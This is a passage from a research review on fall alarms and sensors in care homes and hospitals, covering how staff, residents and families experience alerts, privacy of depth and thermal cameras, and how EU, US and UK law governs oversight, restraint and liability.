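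A short clip may not show every injury, and a stick figure will show less than a full picture. Managers also complained that some clips were too short to show how residents had got up before staff arrived. Capstick and colleagues recommend using playback during emergency calls, but they did not follow up residents who stayed in the home to see whether staff had missed an injury. Until someone does, staff have good reason to call for help if a recording shows a blow to the head, but they should still examine the resident if the fall looks harmless.

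## What caregivers, residents and families report

An alert log can show that nobody came for 20 minutes, but not whether the caregiver was busy, had stopped trusting the system or knew that the resident was at lunch. Researchers have to ask people to learn the reason. Most studies only do that, though ideally researchers would also observe staff, because what staff describe in an interview may differ from what they do on a night shift.

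Researchers also ask staff for their views much more often than they ask residents. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*, an August 2026 review of alarms that sound when someone tries to get up, covers 58 studies, 47 in hospitals and 11 in aged care. Half of the studies covered only the views of staff, while six, all in hospitals, covered only those of patients or families. Staff mostly use these alarms for people with cognitive impairment, but all participants had such impairment in only one study.

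### Why staff use alarms they doubt

The largest collection of staff accounts comes from Australian hospitals. In *Mobilisation Alarm Use in Hospitals and Alignment With Person-Centred Practice*, Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2025) spoke to 451 nurses, 82 allied health staff (such as physiotherapists) and 18 falls managers about bed and chair alarms. These staff worked on 36 wards that used many alarms, 18 of which took part in the alarm-removal trial described earlier.

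Staff described a cycle in which a nurse who is short of time puts an alarm on an unsteady patient because that is quicker than working out why he keeps getting up. The alarm then sounds, often falsely, while she is helping somebody else. Hearing an alarm she cannot answer adds to her stress and leaves her less able to look for causes, so the next unsteady patient gets an alarm too. One nurse said that several alarms at once could "render you immobile".

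Fear of blame makes the cycle hard to break. Staff expected that after a fall, managers and relatives would ask whether the patient had an alarm. One ward manager had staff put chair alarms on patients who were likely to fall anyway, purely to avoid that question at the case review. Removing an alarm felt riskier than adding one, so many patients kept theirs until they went home. In one hospital, senior nurses told staff to use alarms because they thought the guidelines required it, although the hospital had already removed that requirement.

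Participants knew the interviewers were running a trial of removing alarms, which may have encouraged complaints. Nobody observed what staff did. But many participants also defended the alarms. A night nurse with nine or ten patients worried that one might lie on the floor for two hours without anyone knowing.

The 2026 review found less fear of liability in aged care, where some homes' policies discouraged alarms, but the fear had not disappeared. *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia* (Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues, 2017) examined three homes in north-west England that used under-mattress sensors or floor mats. Staff at one home feared being blamed for accidents, although nobody reported that this had ever happened there.

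### Which alerts staff answer

Hall's team interviewed 24 staff, nine relatives and three residents, and spent 175 hours watching daily life in the homes. They often saw staff apparently ignore alarms. When asked later, staff said they were using what they knew about the residents. A nurse explained that her colleagues knew whose alarm was likely to sound, and did not bother to look if that resident was out of the room.

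This is a sensible way to sort alerts. The researchers had seen staff set off alarms by accident while giving care, so an alarm from an empty room may well mean nothing. But the explanation came afterwards, and the study does not report how often staff were right. One resident complained that another kept walking into his room, so somebody could have been on the mat in a supposedly empty bedroom. At another home, staff disagreed about which residents had a bed sensor, so some staff could have taken silence from an unmonitored room as a good sign.

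Other behaviour had more to do with avoiding work. Some staff seemed to leave dead batteries in their pagers or claim that the pagers were broken. They preferred wall units that sounded throughout the building, because pagers left a few senior people with the whole burden. Managers worried that if an alarm went to everyone, nobody would respond. The Australian hospitals had this problem, as staff commonly gave low priority to alarms outside their own section even though all alarms were officially everyone's responsibility.

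Answering one patient's alert can also be unfair to other patients. Considine, Berry and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 nurses on a geriatric ward in Melbourne for *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care*. According to the 2026 review, the nurses worried that patients with alarms drew care away from patients without them.

Staff delay answering some alerts and ignore others. Chang, Kuoppamäki and Östlund (2022), in *Technology scripts in care practice*, interviewed 12 assistant nurses in two Swedish nursing homes and observed them for 32 hours. Residents pressed a wristband button for anything from a fall to a cup of coffee. The researchers saw assistant nurses stop what they were doing to look at the phone. They might then speak to the resident through it or, after lunch, walk to the room so the call would not wake anyone napping. In interviews, the assistant nurses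 said they sometimes left a request until they had finished something more important.

Staff also did not record every alarm they had dealt with, particularly if colleagues already knew about it. A manager relying on the log could therefore think that staff had ignored a resident they had in fact helped.

The Swiss community nurses in *Acceptability Among Community Healthcare Nurses of Intelligent Wireless Sensor-system Technology* had much less information, because they were not in the building. The 17 nurses received a daily message when sensors in a patient's home had recorded a change of more than 20% in the usual routine, and more than half of these alerts were irrelevant. They had to phone or visit to find out which ones mattered. One nurse phoned a woman who had been going out less and felt that her reply amounted to "What's it got to do with you?"

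The nurses could adjust the settings, but after two hours of training they could not tell what a change would do to detection. One said that after finding alerts irrelevant three times and getting no answers, "you give up". The system also missed two falls. A low response rate does not by itself prove alarm fatigue, because a nurse may also leave an alert unanswered after correctly judging that it can wait.

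### When staff trust an alert

Freeman, Otalvaro Zapata and Sargent (2025), in *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors*, studied an under-bed sensor in three care homes in western Canada. It tracks movement, breathing and heart rate, and alerts staff when a resident gets up. The researchers surveyed staff and held four focus groups and one interview, mostly with managers.

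In the survey, 88% of respondents found the display easy to understand, but only 54% trusted the notifications. Judging by the percentages, about 25 people seem to have answered. Three quarters of them worked at the home with 139 sensors, where the system had gone well, so opinion across the three homes may have been less favourable than in the survey.

Staff distrusted the system mostly for practical reasons. Each sensor sent an update every minute, which overloaded weak wi-fi and delayed alerts. Cleaners knocked sensors out of place when they moved beds. The readings were wrong for one very light resident and for two residents who shared a bed. Staff trusted the system more where a colleague had time to teach others how to use it and the network was reliable. One home had little of that support during its one-month trial, and its sensors were taken out afterwards. Staff in Cornwall lost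 trust for similar reasons.

More trust is not always better, because staff are right to doubt alerts if they arrive late. It would be more useful to ask whether staff know in which situations the system fails. For instance, it may miss a resident who weighs very little.

Staff also valued information that needed no quick response. A manager said sleep records had helped nurses convince doctors that a resident's sleeping medication was not working. After residents had a bad night, one home replaced chair exercises with a film.

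### Fewer rounds

Canadian staff said that the bed sensors had reduced night checks. A nurse at the largest site used to open each door every hour to listen for breathing, and sometimes had to shake a resident gently to make sure they were all right. With the sensor, she could let people sleep. That benefits residents, but nobody counted the checks before and after the sensors were introduced. Researchers did count them in the Swiss trial of a bed monitor described earlier, and checks fell about as much on the wards that received no alerts as on those that did.

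The Swedish study shows the risk of staff waiting for an alarm. An assistant nurse said that, thanks to the wristbands, she no longer had to watch residents or make regular checks. While the system was down for maintenance, staff went round every 15 minutes, and one of them found a man sitting on the floor eight minutes after he had last been seen safe. She thought they would have found him sooner with the alarm working, but that is true only if he had pressed the button. Fleming and Brayne found that people who fall alone rarely do.

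An automatic detector would solve that problem, but it would not have helped one resident in the same study, because she had not fallen. She had difficulty using the toilet and was too shy to call for help, so she sat there for an hour. An assistant nurse who knew the resident's routine realised that something was wrong because the resident had not got up at her usual time.

According to the 2026 review, some care homes have removed alarms because they were concerned that staff had come to wait for the alarm instead of anticipating what residents needed. In the Australian hospitals, most nurses had never worked without alarms and expected falls to rise if the alarms were removed, while older colleagues were more confident of managing without them. These accounts are consistent with the experiments on automation bias, but no study here measured whether staff became worse at observing residents.

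Distrust of alarms can also make staff more watchful. The review describes care-home staff who made extra rounds to check that alarms were on and in the right place. An Australian nurse said an alarm made her "double vigilant", because it might not be working.

### How residents experience alarms

Residents' answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. Patients mostly rated alarms as comfortable and unobtrusive in questionnaires, but in interviews, according to the 2026 review, accounts of feeling offended, restricted or watched far outweighed accounts of reassurance. Questions about comfort give patients little chance to say that they resent being told to sit down again.

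Residents also change their behaviour because of alarms. Australian nurses described a patient who called hers the "dobber" (Australian slang for an informer) because it alerted staff when she moved. Others jumped over the floor mat to avoid setting it off, which is more dangerous than walking across it. In other studies, some patients set off the alarm deliberately because it brought a nurse faster than the call bell did.

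The three residents Hall's team could interview did not seem to mind being monitored. One thought it was important for staff to know where people are as they get older. Another cared about privacy from a resident who kept coming into his room, not from staff. Three interviews with people able to hold a conversation are weak evidence of what the other residents thought.

One of the English homes introduced location tags to let residents move around more freely. When staff explained this, residents replied that they could already go where they liked, although the front door was locked. In practice, staff found the tags more useful for preventing fights. One resident grew so attached to her tag that she became anxious without it, so staff gave her a non-working one to wear on outings.

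The same home respected a woman's refusal of a floor mat even after she had fallen out of bed and hurt herself. Its deputy manager said people were "entitled to make a bad choice". The 2026 review describes other homes that involved residents and families in such decisions, where staff thought taking away people's freedom was worse than falls. In homes that avoided the discussion, staff used more alarms and saw falls as a huge problem.

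### Relief and worry for families

Relatives often want monitoring, even if it means less privacy. A Canadian manager said that families used to ask how long a resident had been on the floor, and that staff could now tell them. *Distant Presence*, a 2026 study of care workers, cites earlier interviews in which relatives felt that monitoring made life easier and safer. In those interviews, the people with dementia were seldom aware of the monitoring, so it may reassure only their relatives.

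Relatives' relief can also rest on a misunderstanding, as staff in several studies said that relatives thought an alarm practically guaranteed safety. One Australian nurse compared this to believing in an antibiotic, and another said relatives had sworn at her because a patient had fallen without an alarm. Such expectations are part of why staff use alarms they doubt. Not all relatives share them, and a son in Hall's study called preventing falls "the million dollar question".

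When a parent lives alone, alerts may go to the family, who then have to deal with the false ones too. For *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values*, Berridge, Chan and Choi (2019) interviewed 20 residents (11 of them immigrants), 11 emergency contacts (mostly relatives) and ten staff in six subsidised housing blocks in an American city. Motion sensors in the flats alerted a call centre, which rang the resident, then the family and sometimes an ambulance.

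Chinese and Korean residents gave up the system most often. According to their social workers, the parents could not bear having bothered their children, even though the children did not complain about being woken or called at work. Many had accepted the sensors only to please the social worker. Some also rejected the system's premise that everyone wants to be rescued as fast as possible, and said they were ready to die when their time came.

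None of the more than 200 Russian-speaking residents accepted the system. They wanted a person to help them and asked, "Why should I depend on a piece of plastic for my life?"

False alerts also did practical harm. An emergency crew broke down a Korean woman's door while she was out, and the building's superintendent told her to pay for the door. She did not speak enough English to argue. The call centre greeted everybody in English, so a social worker taught her clients to shout "Chinese!" if they needed help. Much of this evidence comes from social workers, and the numbers are too small to generalise about whole nationalities, but a service that calls residents in a language they do not understand will be slow to find out whether they have fallen.

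### When community workers answer

*A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* (2026) tested a different arrangement with 48 older people on low incomes in the American Pacific Northwest. Sensors monitored changes in sleep, meals, washing and activity. An alert went first to the resident, then to a friend or relative, and then to a community health worker, who could involve a nurse. Several health workers spoke the residents' languages.

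Over about six months, the system sent 4,719 alerts, roughly one per home every two days. Residents answered about 9% of the alerts, and their friends or relatives answered about 8%. Health workers and nurses answered 78%, usually hours later. No action was needed in 93% of cases. The 1,060 conversations that followed alerts led to 72 interventions, such as advice to drink more or check blood sugar. In four or five cases, the nurse recommended urgent care.

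Residents rated the service 8.7 out of 10 on average, though 15 of the 48 gave no rating. They most valued talking to a health worker or nurse. One woman said that seeing the sensor light up at night made her feel less alone, but others found the flashing bothersome. The high rating is therefore better evidence for regular phone calls than for the sensors, and a trial could compare the two.

One participant assumed she was well because there had been no alert, although she had symptoms and the researchers had warned everyone not to assume this. Residents, like staff, can evidently rely on the absence of alerts. The project also excluded people with dementia and did not handle emergencies, so it cannot show whether community workers could respond to fall alerts.

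### Agreeing to something you may forget

A person with dementia may agree to a sensor one day and be puzzled by it the next. In the Australian hospitals, staff often introduced alarms without consulting patients, saying they would not understand or remember. Some staff hid the alarms. "We just trick them, we put it under the sheet," one nurse said. But according to the 2026 review, patients with cognitive impairment often notice that an alarm is in use and may misinterpret its purpose if nobody explains it.

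Residents and families may also see an alarm differently from the people who chose it. In a British study in the review, 30% of patients and relatives considered alarms a form of restraint, compared with 21% of staff.

Hall's team faced the same difficulty in recruiting residents for their study. They asked someone close to each resident, usually a relative, whether the resident would have wanted to take part. At every meeting, the researcher watched for signs that the resident was content or wanted to stop. Whatever the law requires, a care home could treat a sensor the same way and reconsider it whenever the resident seems upset by it.

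A resident's dislike of a ceiling sensor would be harder to see. Residents can step over a floor mat they dislike or take off a tag, but a resident who can no longer explain herself has no way to refuse a device she doesn't have to wear or touch. Staff would have to show her the sensor from time to time and notice how she reacts.

### Do depth and heat images feel more private?

People seem to prefer depth cameras, which show only an outline, to ordinary cameras. In the focus groups for *Attitudes and perspectives of older adults on technologies for assessing frailty*, 14 participants said they would not be comfortable with an ordinary camera at home. All participants were more positive about a depth camera. One would accept it even in the bedroom, because it would not show her face or what she was wearing. In *Patient and public involvement in the co-design and assessment of unobtrusive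 sensing*, members of the public who advised on the research also objected to cameras in bedrooms and preferred contactless sensors to wearable ones.

But the focus group participants seem to have been imagining these devices rather than living with them. Other evidence is scarce, because most of the studies in *Barriers and Facilitators to Older Adults' Acceptance of Camera-Based Active and Assisted*, a 2024 review, tested only ordinary cameras.

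An outline also protects privacy less than it appears to. In a single room, everybody knows whose outline it is, and a sequence of outlines can show when the resident uses the commode or who visits at night. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* warns that people and their activities are identifiable in thermal images unless software processes the images further, although very low-resolution images reveal much less.

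The strongest reason to think that privacy concerns would remain comes from systems that produce no pictures. The Swiss woman who objected to a nurse's call had only motion sensors. So did the American residents who remained convinced that theirs were cameras, even though social workers avoided words such as "monitor" and "image". Some people left the community project because they felt it invaded their privacy. They were troubled that somebody would know what they were doing or question them about it.

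Depth and heat sensors probably ease the fear of being seen undressed or recognised, but not the feeling of being watched. A man with dementia interviewed for *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance* said that if a camera followed him around, he would rather go somewhere else. He meant a video camera, but a resident who sees a small device on the ceiling may not know the difference. Staff could show her what the sensor records and tell her who sees it. They could also let her choose the level of detail, as residents in Lancashire could.

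## Rules on oversight, alarms and monitoring

A care home's duties to a resident monitored by a ceiling sensor depend on the country and on how the manufacturer describes the product. Few rules mention fall detectors, so most of these duties come from general law on medical devices, artificial intelligence and care.

| Place | Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Medical Device Regulation | Applies |
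| EU | AI Act: supporting staff's understanding of AI | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| EU | AI Act: human oversight and users' duties | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| US | Device law, with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance | Applies; the FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 |
| US | Federal nursing-home guidance on restraints and alarms | Applies; April 2025 version |
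| England | Care regulations and guidance on surveillance | Applies |
| Great Britain | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Applies |
| England and Wales | Mental Capacity Act 2005 | Applies |

### When a fall detector is a medical device in the EU

Under the Medical Device Regulation, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as monitoring or predicting disease, or diagnosing an injury. Both the label and advertising count as evidence of that intention. According to BfArM, the German device regulator, the intended purpose also helps determine the risk class, which the maker must work out for each product.

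Two identical ceiling sensors can therefore have different legal statuses. A maker that sells one only to call staff to a person on the floor can argue that it is a safety alarm, like a smoke detector. That argument is much weaker if the maker claims that changes in walking will reveal an infection.

National authorities decide doubtful cases. Their joint working group records its agreements in MDCG's *Manual on borderline and classification for medical devices* (2026), which is not legally binding. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran notes in *EU borderline manual for medical devices* that the MDCG manual has few digital-health examples. One example, a temperature sensor that tracks whether a patient wears a back brace, gives makers of fall alarms little guidance.

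Devices fall into four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. According to the rule quoted by the consultancy Johner Institute, software that monitors "physiological processes" is class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. Software outside these categories is class I.

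The regulation does not define "physiological process". Walking could well be one, but lying on the floor is harder to classify as one. A gait monitor with medical claims is therefore likely to be class IIa or higher, while a plain fall alarm might be class I, if it is a medical device.

### When that makes it high-risk AI

A medical device's class affects whether its AI counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk only if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Class IIa devices and above need that assessment, but ordinary class I devices do not. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, which could cover some less common products.

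| What the maker sells | Probable status | Oversight duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a person on the floor, no medical claims | Not high-risk | Never |
| The same alarm as a class I medical device | Not high-risk | Never |
| Gait monitor sold to detect illness | High-risk, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Sensor that identifies residents by their gait | Possibly high-risk, as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
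| Software that decides who gets an ambulance first | High-risk, as emergency dispatch | 2 December 2027 |

The fourth row could affect makers who try to separate a resident's walks from those of her visitors.

The dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026. It also changed the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Makers therefore have to consider how their AI could realistically fail as well as its stated purpose, as the law firm Paul Weiss points out in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

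A maker could not avoid the definition of a safety component just by calling a fall alarm a convenience. But a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment. The amendment excludes assessments that concern only radio interference, so a Wi-Fi connection would not make a ceiling sensor high-risk.

Oddly, the strictest duties may cover a gait report that a nurse reads the next morning but not an alarm that needs an immediate response. This follows from the wording of the rules, but an authority might classify a particular product differently.

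### What the Act will require of makers and care homes

Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system. A fall detector might therefore need to show on its screen when its view is blocked or its sensor is offline. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and overseers who can disregard alerts can also dismiss a real fall.

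Article 26 covers "deployers", the organisations or professionals that use a system. A care home that deploys a high-risk system must:

- follow the maker's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- report serious incidents, and stop using the system if it presents a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
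- tell staff before it introduces the system at work

A daughter who receives alerts about her mother is not a deployer, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 26 places the duty to assign oversight on the organisation, so a night worker does not become personally liable under it for dismissing an alert.

The EU postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, lists human oversight and automatic logging among the postponed obligations.

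Many systems will have even longer to comply. A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them, provided the design does not change significantly. A home that buys a sensor in 2029 should therefore ask when that model first went on sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could matter to homes run by a local council.

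The maker's design duties under Article 14 may also shrink. Where device law already gives equal protection, the European Commission can limit certain articles of the Act for medical devices, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify how. Those articles include Article 14 but not Article 26, which covers the care home's duties, so this change is less likely to reduce the care home's duties than the maker's.

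Makers and deployers of AI systems, whether high-risk or not, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the people on whom they use it. Since July the European Union has made clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A care home could reasonably start by teaching staff when its sensor misses falls.

### Devices, wellness products and decision support in the US

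American law also defines a medical device by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease or other condition. In 2016 Congress excluded some software from this definition. Wellness software is excluded if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Decision-support software is excluded only if it advises a health professional who can independently review the reasons for the advice, and does not analyse medical images or certain signals.

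A fall alarm fits neither exclusion well. The alert often goes to a care assistant or a relative, and a message such as "possible fall, room 12" includes no reasons for them to review. Even so, the alarm is a device only if its intended use meets the definition.

The FDA regulates one device similar to a fall detector, a battery-powered monitor under the mattress that signals when a patient tries to leave bed. It is in class I, the lowest-risk class, and makers do not normally need FDA clearance before selling it. A ceiling sensor does not fit that description. A gait monitor sold to predict falls or detect illness is more likely to need FDA review than one that counts steps for exercise.

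### When an alarm may act as a restraint

The more detailed rules for American nursing homes come from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency whose standards they must meet to receive its funding. Its guidance for inspectors covers "position change alarms", which are devices that monitor a resident's movement and alert staff. The term includes bed pads, floor mats and infrared beams, but not door alarms for people who wander. CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025) lists changes to other parts of the restraint guidance but none to the passage on alarms.

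An alarm that the resident can hear may act as a restraint if she stays still to avoid setting it off. She may find the noise embarrassing or mistake it for a warning. The guidance lists reduced mobility, incontinence and disturbed sleep among the possible harms.

If an alarm does restrain a resident, the home needs a medical symptom that justifies it, a practitioner's order, evidence that less restrictive measures failed and regular reviews. A risk of falling does not generally count as such a symptom. A relative's request does not authorise a restraint, and the resident can refuse it. If staff use the alarm because they are too busy to watch the resident, that would suggest the restraint is for their convenience, which the rules prohibit. Several reasons Australian hospital nurses gave for using alarms would therefore count against an American nursing home.

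CMS's *Advance Guidance for Appendix PP*, an earlier draft memo, concluded that the evidence did not support using alarms to prevent falls. The current guidance reaches the same conclusion, which broadly fits the results of the hospital trials described earlier.

A silent ceiling sensor is harder to classify as a restraint. The general definition of a physical restraint covers only things attached to or next to the resident's body, and the guidance on alarms is mainly about sound. But inspectors also use CMS's *Physical Restraints Critical Element Pathway* (2023) when they see a practice that may restrict movement. If staff answered every silent alert by telling a resident to get back into bed, that practice could restrict her movement even if the sensor did not. An alert sent only after a fall carries less of this risk.

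These federal rules do not cover assisted living, which the states regulate. The homes in the SafelyYou studies were of that kind.

### Monitoring and consent in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects care homes against regulations that require safe care, safe use of equipment, consent, dignity and accurate records. Its guidance on surveillance neither requires nor bans monitoring. Under that guidance, a home should have a clear purpose for monitoring, consider less intrusive options, consult the people affected and assess the risks to their privacy.

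The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices. Its guidance on software also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Great Britain has its own device regulations, so a product's class in the EU does not determine its class there. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs consent for people with dementia in England and Wales. Staff must assume that a resident can decide about a sensor unless there is evidence that she cannot, and must give her practical help to understand it before concluding that she cannot decide. An unwise choice does not prove that she lacks capacity, so the English home that respected a woman's refusal of a floor mat acted in line with the Act, assuming she understood the risk.

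If a resident cannot make the decision, staff may act in her best interests. They have to consider her past and present wishes, consult people close to her where practicable, and look for a less restrictive option. A son can consent for her only if he has legal authority, such as a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare.

If staff use alerts to stop her moving around, they must also reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her, and it must be proportionate to that harm. Monitoring can also form part of arrangements that deprive her of her liberty, which need separate legal authorisation. Data-protection law applies too, because a record of her falls is health information. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own capacity laws.

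### An alert that somebody dismissed

Suppose the woman who slid off her bed at five in the morning was in a home that pays an outside company to review alerts. The reviewer sees a warm shape, takes it for heat left in the bedding and closes the alert, so nobody checks on her until day staff find her at seven with a broken hip.

| Who | Main duty | Record that would help to show whether they met it |
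|---|---|---|
| Maker | A safe product with accurate instructions and known limits | Test results, instructions, software version |
| Care home | Safe care, enough trained staff, a workable procedure for alerts | Rota, training records, care plan, contract with the reviewer |
| Reviewer | Reasonable care in following the procedure | Time, name, image seen, reason for closing the alert |
| Night staff | The planned checks, with or without an alert | Signed or electronic record of each check |
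| Day staff | Examine her, get medical help, report the fall | Incident form, record of the emergency call |

In the EU today, Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to this case. The case would depend on national care and negligence law, and on device law if the sensor is a medical device. From August 2028, if the system were high-risk and not exempt as an older model, the deployer would also have to show that the reviewer had suitable training, authority and support.

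In an American nursing home, inspectors could examine whether the resident had adequate supervision. CMS also has them check whether staff respond promptly to residents' requests for help, but it is unclear whether an automatic alert counts as one. If the sensor is a medical device and may have contributed to the injury, the home must report the injury to the manufacturer. If the resident died, the home must also report the death to the FDA.

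An English home would have to notify the CQC of a serious injury like this. Under its duty of candour, it would also have to tell the woman, or somebody acting for her, what had happened and apologise.

The reviewer's dismissal of the alert does not by itself prove negligence. A court would ask what a reasonable person in the reviewer's position would have done with the information available. If the home's procedure allowed reviewers to close alerts on the strength of one unclear image, much of the fault may lie with the procedure. Hiring a reviewer or buying a sensor does not relieve the home of its own duty to provide safe care.

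There may be little evidence of why someone dismissed an alert. If a device stores only its conclusions, its records can show when the person closed the alert but not what they saw. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough, because an injured person in England usually has three years to bring a claim, and longer if they lack mental capacity. A home should save the full record as soon as it discovers that a dismissed alert was real.

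### Questions the law leaves open

It is unclear who the deployer would be in this example. The home chose the system, but the review company uses it to make the decision, so both might have duties under Article 26. Their contract can divide the work, but it does not determine how an authority would interpret the Act.

Software updates raise a similar problem. An older model keeps its exemption until its design changes significantly, but the amendment does not specify whether retraining the software counts as a significant change. It is therefore unclear whether an update like those that made Junca and Junca's language model miss more falls would end the exemption.

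None of these rules explicitly requires a visit after every alert, and how much checking is enough would depend on the facts. A home can reduce the uncertainty with a written policy that nobody may close a fall alert until someone has spoken to the resident or seen that she is safe.
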